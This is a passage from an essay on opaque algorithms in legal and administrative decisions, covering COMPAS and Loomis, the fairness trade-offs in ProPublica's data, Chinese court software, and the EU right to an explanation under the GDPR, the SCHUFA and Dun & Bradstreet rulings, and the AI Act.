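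In criminal justice, the evidence that simple models can match black boxes is fairly good. Rudin and colleagues cite several interpretable models that predict reoffending as accurately as black boxes, using little more than age and past crimes. Some are short enough for a judge to memorise. Abrahamson cited a study in which four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS. Chesterman cites research in which machine learning was more accurate than traditional statistics but less transparent, so whether a simple model is as accurate may depend on the data. Rudin's rule deals sensibly with that uncertainty, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever chooses the system. It also adds a response missing from Chesterman's list, which is to use a different model. Loomis would still have had two of his complaints, since a simple formula can also count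 a defendant's sex, and it too describes groups.

### What opacity can hide

An opaque system may make inferior decisions because nobody can find its mistakes. Sometimes the concealment is deliberate, as when Volkswagen wrote software to cheat emissions tests, but often it is not. COMPAS has 137 inputs, which leaves plenty of room for typing errors, and Rudin and colleagues mention documented cases of people who received wrong scores because their criminal records were wrong. Chesterman's remedy is to test and verify such systems, and to measure success by whether decisions improve. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS for statewide use in 2012, but four years later it had not completed a study of how well the software worked on the state's population.

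Opacity may also hide impermissible decisions. Even if there were statistical support for longer sentences for people of a particular race, no judge could lawfully impose them on that basis. Amazon built a program to screen job applicants' résumés and trained it on ten years of data, then shut it down after programmers discovered that it had learned to rank women below men. Chesterman compares this to intentional discrimination, which seems strained, since nobody had told the program to prefer men. His remedy is an audit for bias. Software is easier to test than a human employer in one way, because an auditor can change "woman" to "man" in an application, run it again and compare the results. This works only if the owner gives the auditor access to the program.

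Chesterman's third harm can occur even if the decision is accurate and unbiased. Courts, and many public authorities, owe people a decision made by the proper person, through a proper process, and for reasons the public can understand. An unexplained decision lacks this process legitimacy. The remedy is for a human decision-maker to give reasons and answer for them. If that person cannot explain the decision, Chesterman thinks it may be as though they had improperly handed it to someone else.

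In medicine, by contrast, regulators approve drugs that work in clinical trials even if nobody knows quite how they work, and Chesterman accepts this as output-based legitimacy. Patients also hear about the risks and make the important decisions themselves, whereas a defendant does not agree to be sentenced. Sentencing also has no single result that a trial could measure, because a sentence is supposed to punish, deter, rehabilitate and protect the public. COMPAS addresses only the risk of reoffending and the need for treatment.

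A doctor may treat a patient according to what usually happens to similar patients, but punishing someone because similar people reoffend means punishing them for fitting a stereotype. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failed supervision could get a medium or high score for violence without ever having been violent. Chesterman (2021), in *Opacity*, adds that even if a sentencing program produces just results for a whole class of offenders, it may still be open to challenge unless someone can explain in court why the result is just for the individual offender. But judges, like doctors, already make forecasts when they consider public safety, and Chesterman accepts this when they choose within a range of sentences or consider early release.

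### ProPublica's figures and Chouldechova's equation

In May 2016, two months before the Wisconsin ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published a study of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them with criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a score of five or more as higher risk.

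| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share scored as higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share scored as low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those scored as higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the first two rows and concluded that the software was biased against black defendants. Northpointe relied on the last row to argue that a higher-risk score meant much the same whatever the defendant's race. Another group of critics, Flores and colleagues, made a similar point about each score from one to ten. ProPublica replied that things look very different to the people the software wrongly classifies as future criminals.

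*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified an error in how the reporters assembled their data. The error raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the first two rows of the table. Rudin and colleagues disputed a separate finding, that black defendants received higher scores even after adjusting for age, criminal history and other factors, and argued that ProPublica had not adjusted for age correctly. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) goes too far in dismissing ProPublica's findings as "not validated", because the gap in error rates is real. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found it in the same data and explained why it arises.

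Her explanation is an equation that holds for any group of people whom a test sorts into high and low risk:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the test labels low risk. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it labels high risk.

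Suppose a test has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, half reoffend, so p is 0.5. The test labels 65% of the 500 reoffenders high risk, or 325 people. Since only 60% of the people it labels high risk reoffend, it also wrongly labels about 217 of the 500 non-reoffenders, or 43%. In the second group, p is 0.4. The test labels 260 of the 400 reoffenders high risk and wrongly labels about 173 of the 600 non-reoffenders, or 29%. The label is equally reliable in both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is much more likely to receive it in the first.

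In Broward County, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, by ProPublica's measure. Because these rates differ, an imperfect test whose high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. The equation does not determine the size of the gap. The actual gap in false positive rates was wider than in the example because the false negative rates also differed. The figures for p are also questionable because they count arrests, and police may arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct.

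Publishing the formula would not settle this dispute. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age, which is about as transparent as a model can be, was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard. ProPublica had measured the error rates without seeing the formula. Disclosure would help show why the scores differ, but somebody would still have to decide which kind of inequality is impermissible. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. This is a problem for Chesterman's second remedy, because an auditor needs a standard to audit against, and Chesterman concedes that discrimination law rarely provides a bright line. A legislature or court would have to choose a standard and defend it.

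### Chinese courts

Chesterman thinks the Chinese legal system may show where Western courts are heading. China wanted more consistent judgments, but review by a judge's superiors had proved impractical and undermined the judge who had heard the case. Judges were therefore required to search for similar cases before deciding. Some local courts experimented with software that automatically sent the judge similar cases, or issued an "abnormal judgment warning" if the proposed decision departed too far from them. In 2017, a district of Suzhou tried out a system that drafted summary criminal judgments with one click, including the grounds and the sentence.

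A warning might catch a careless or corrupt judge, but it might also discourage a good one from treating an unusual case as unusual. The Suzhou system raises a different worry from COMPAS, which supplied a number without reasons. A defendant in Suzhou could receive a judgment with a full set of reasons that no judge had worked through. The judgment would appear to have process legitimacy, and an appeal court might not be able to tell that the judge hadn't done the reasoning.

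China's Supreme People's Court addressed part of this problem in a December 2022 opinion. The court said that AI may not replace judges in deciding cases, that AI results may serve only as a reference, and that judges remain responsible for their judgments. This is close to Roggensack's position that a judge may consider a score but not rely on it, and it is just as hard to enforce against a busy judge who accepts every AI draft.

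### The judge as a black box

During Loomis's appeal, Christine Remington, the lawyer for the state, said that nobody knows what is going on in a judge's head either: "it's a black box, too." Philosophers have made the same argument. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues worry that people hold software to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. In one experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice and gave sincere reasons for a choice they had not made.

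One answer is that the law does not need to know what really moved a judge, because an appeal court can overturn a sentence if the judge's stated reasons are bad. Loomis had no comparable reasons from COMPAS to appeal against. France has gone unusually far to keep judges' decision-making opaque. Since 2019, it has been a crime there to publish data analysis that reveals or predicts how particular judges decide.

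Peters (2022) offers another answer in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. People who give a reason tend to commit themselves to it, partly because others will criticise them if they act inconsistently. In follow-ups to the photograph experiment, people who had defended the wrong face went on choosing it. An explanation program added to a black box has no such effect. If it reports that a prediction was based on age when the system used ethnicity, the system will go on using ethnicity until a programmer notices.

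Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and he knows of no study that has directly compared the two kinds of explanation. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, likewise defend a higher standard for algorithms only in certain situations. Peters's argument is also about future decisions, so it cannot be used to find out why Loomis went to prison. It does give some value to Horne's claim that the score made no difference, although nobody can check whether that was true. Horne said publicly that the crime and the record were enough, so he would have to justify giving probation to the next man with the same crime and record but a low score.

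## The right to an explanation and the limits on delegating public decisions

No law specifically entitled Eric Loomis to an explanation of his risk score, so he had to rely on the general guarantee of due process. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, goes further by restricting decisions that software makes alone and giving people a right to information about them. Chesterman thought this offered stronger protection than people had elsewhere, but he doubted that a right to an explanation, if it existed, would achieve much in practice. The EU's highest court has since decided two cases about credit scores that tested several of his doubts.

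### What the GDPR says

Under Article 22, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include its own safeguards.

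Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about its significance and likely consequences. A 1995 directive had already given people a right to know the logic of automatic processing, but Chesterman found little sign that anyone had debated or litigated it. The word "meaningful" was new, and was added as people were becoming more aware of how opaque many algorithms were.

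In his autonomy article, Chesterman says it would have been unrealistic for the EU to require a person to approve every decision in advance, because that would outlaw many widespread practices. He adds that the requirement would probably be useless, because people would soon rubber-stamp the decisions.

### Whether the right exists

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of a particular decision. The phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the regulation but is not binding by itself. Article 22 does not include an explanation among the safeguards it requires. On this view, Article 15 requires only a general overview of how the system works. A refused applicant might learn that the software considers income and payment history,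 but not why it refused her.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to an explanation, whatever it is called. They thought the information should at least let people exercise their other rights, and it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it. The official working party of European data protection regulators leaned towards the narrower reading. It wanted companies to describe the consequences of the processing "rather than an explanation of a particular decision", and to find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria.

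The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. The court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result it reached. Much like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it. The court also used the recital that Wachter and her co-authors had considered too weak to create a right, but only to interpret Article 15, which is binding.

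The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex they are, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complicated formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had thought CK should receive more information so that she could check the company's account: the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. She had good reason to check it, because the information she received showed very good credit, while the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. The CJEU said that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any such discrepancy. But an explanation simple enough for CK to understand may not contain enough detail for her to verify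 it, so someone else may have to check it.

### When a person makes the final decision

Chesterman worried that the right to an explanation would not cover decisions in which a human uses advice from an opaque system. The working party had said that token human involvement does not exempt a decision, and that a reviewer needs authority, competence and access to all the relevant data. Its guidance did not settle what happens when one company produces a score and another acts on it.

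That was the situation in the *SCHUFA* case, which the CJEU (2023) decided before *Dun & Bradstreet*. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

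The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Wisconsin court had reasoned almost the other way in *Loomis*, where it concluded that the defendant had been at no disadvantage partly because the judge did not know the formula either.

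This only partly closes the gap that worried Chesterman. A lender that treats a score as one consideration among several may fall outside the ruling, and outsiders will often find it difficult to tell how much weight the score carried. The CJEU also did not ban credit scoring. It left the German court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scores with adequate safeguards, though the German court had serious doubts.

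France had already gone further for public decisions. Under a 2016 law, an administrative body that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must say so in the decision. If the person affected asks, the body must also disclose the rules and main features of the processing. A 2017 decree requires it to disclose the parameters and their weights as well, in intelligible form. The law can also cover decisions by an official who relies on a score, because it does not require the decision to be fully automated. Chesterman thought it extremely difficult to make these disclosures both intelligible and complete without exposing trade secrets or helping people to game the system.

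Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (2024) extends a similar idea to private organisations. It covers decisions based on the output of most systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness. If a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They can do so even if the software did not make the decision alone. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it supplements the GDPR.

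The Act as passed set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that EU negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026 on a new timetable for the rules on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk rules but depends on their definition of a high-risk system, so people may find Article 86 hard to use until those rules apply.

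In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22, including one to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The campaign group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that member states' first compromise draft appeared to have dropped the changes to the article's structure. The states were still negotiating other GDPR amendments in April 2026. Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has relaxed the equivalent rule. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more solely automated decisions if organisations provide safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data.

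### Secrets, crime and decisions nobody notices

The GDPR's recitals say that access to data should not harm trade secrets, and Chesterman expected this to limit any right to an explanation. Austria had gone further and excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's and may still decide in the company's favour. This resembles Chesterman's remedy for proprietary opacity, which is a court order.

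Chesterman's point about criminal justice still stands. The GDPR does not apply when authorities process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. A 2016 directive restricts solely automated decisions in that field, but its right of access does not mention the logic involved in them. A European defendant in Loomis's position might get more help from the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, since the Act's high-risk list includes some systems that law enforcement authorities use to predict reoffending. However, EU or national law can restrict that right.

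People also have to know that there is something to challenge. Chesterman thought that only the most motivated people would ask for an explanation, and CK's experience supports him. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling refused to, and more than five years later CK was still in litigation over a €10 phone contract.

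Some of the newer rules depend less on the affected person's persistence. France requires the authority to say that it used an algorithm without being asked, and the AI Act imposes a comparable duty to inform people about some high-risk systems. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which a company must obey even if nobody complains.

Finally, Chesterman worried that the right to an explanation would end up like consent in data protection, which gives companies formal permission without any real agreement between equals. His example is the British retailer GameStation, which one April Fool's Day added a clause to its terms and conditions surrendering the customer's immortal soul. More than 7,000 people clicked "I accept". The comparison fits Article 22 particularly well because explicit consent is one of the exceptions that allow automated decisions. An explanation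 could become just as empty if companies sent everyone the same letter about "income and payment history". *Dun & Bradstreet* makes such a letter harder to defend, because the explanation has to cover what the company actually did with the person's data.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a bank loan. A credit agency gives her a score of 48, and the bank almost always refuses anyone below 55. Under *SCHUFA*, the agency has made an automated decision about her. The agency probably has no contract with her, so it needs either her explicit consent or a national law that authorises the scoring and protects her interests. Without either, the score breaches Article 22 even if it is accurate.

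She can then ask the agency how it reached the score. If it claims the answer is a trade secret, a regulator or court must see the information and decide how much to disclose to her. If a bank employee had genuinely weighed the whole application and the score had played only a small part, the GDPR right might not apply. She might still be able to use Article 86 against the bank, but none of these rules gives her a right to the loan.

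In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation, proposed this kind with Chris Russell in a later article. Suppose the agency calculates its score as

score = 50 − 8m + 2y

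where m is the number of payments she has missed in the past two years and y is the number of years she has lived at her address. She has missed one payment and lived there for three years, so her score is 50 − 8 + 6 = 48. With no missed payment it would have been 56, and the bank would probably have lent her the money. It would also have reached 55 if she had lived there for six and a half years.

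Both statements are true, and the agency has to choose which to give her. The usual method is to look for the smallest change that would produce a different result, but there is no neutral way to compare a missed payment with three and a half years at an address. The first explanation is more useful if the agency's record is wrong and she paid on time. The second might prompt her to ask why the agency penalises people who have recently moved. Neither explanation shows whether a missed payment justifies deducting eight points.

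An engineer can find a counterfactual for a deep-learning model without understanding its internal workings, by changing an input and running the model again, as an auditor does to test for bias. Natural opacity is therefore less of an obstacle to this kind of explanation than Chesterman's account might suggest. Choosing a helpful counterfactual is harder when a system has thousands of inputs, or when it takes free text as input and small changes of wording affect the result.

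Researchers have found it difficult to fully explain how a large model works. That difficulty supports Chesterman's more cautious wording in the book, but a bank may still be able to tell an applicant which missed payment changed the outcome.

Chesterman anticipated this outcome and had reservations about it. In *Transparency* (2021), a chapter of *We, the Robots?*, he observes that regulators are starting to "cede ground" by accepting explanations of adverse decisions instead of transparency about the decision-making process. A counterfactual is an explanation of this kind. It helps one person with one refusal, but it would not reveal that an agency was consistently giving low scores to recent immigrants. In the introduction to *We, the Robots?*, he therefore proposes to supplement explanations with impact assessments, audits and an ombudsperson. In the earlier opacity article, he had mainly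 pointed out that people might not know they had been harmed, but in the book he wanted institutions that could look for the harm themselves.

### The old rules about officials

For decisions by public authorities, Chesterman thinks that traditional administrative law may be more effective than a right to an explanation. He draws on work by the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe. For example, a statute might put a housing officer in charge of allocating emergency flats, and she might start using software to rank the families who apply.

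A court would first ask who has the power to decide. If the officer may not hand the decision to a contractor, she should not be able to hand it to a program either. She may use the ranking as advice, but the statute gives her discretion, and she would unlawfully fetter it if she always followed the ranking without considering whether a family's circumstances called for a different decision. This limit applies even when the program only assists the officer, a situation Article 22 may not cover.

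The officer may also have to give reasons for her decision. The common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but statutes often do, and the courts require them for judicial or quasi-judicial decisions. If the officer owes a family reasons and the software prevents her from giving them, a court could find the decision irrational. It could also set the decision aside because she cannot show that she considered the relevant facts and ignored the irrelevant ones.

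In *Groves v HMRC* (2018), which Chesterman discusses in the autonomy article, HMRC, the British tax authority, had penalised Peter Groves for filing late. He objected that the notice had come from a computer and had no signature or officer's name. The statute allowed "an officer of the Board" to give such a notice, and the tribunal decided that this meant "a real 'flesh and blood' officer". Chesterman adds that computerised decisions were not unlawful in themselves. The result depended on the wording of one statute, and a first-tier tribunal's decisions do not bind other tribunals.

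Parliament soon changed the law. Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 lets HMRC itself do what tax law permits one of its officers to do, including by computer, and specifically covers notices to file a return. The section applies retrospectively, except in some cases that courts or tribunals had already decided. *Groves* is therefore a poor guide to current tax law, but it shows how easily a legislature can remove an objection based on delegation that rests only on the wording of a statute.

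The remedy is also weaker where the authority has no duty to give reasons. The family that was refused a flat would have to persuade a court that the officer had made a legal error, with little evidence of how she decided. Chesterman calls this the "Catch-22 of opacity". Constitutional law sometimes helps. In the United States, people have successfully used due process to challenge opaque decisions to stop their benefits or dismiss them from teaching jobs, though Chesterman counts only a handful of such cases. The French disclosure rules are more dependable because they give people some of the evidence they need before they go to court.

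National parliaments in the EU have less freedom than the British Parliament to authorise automation. The CJEU held in *SCHUFA* that a law permitting a solely automated decision that significantly affects someone must at least let that person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result. If a late-filing penalty counts as such a decision, a taxpayer in Groves's position could insist on dealing with a human officer, but only after the computer had imposed the penalty.
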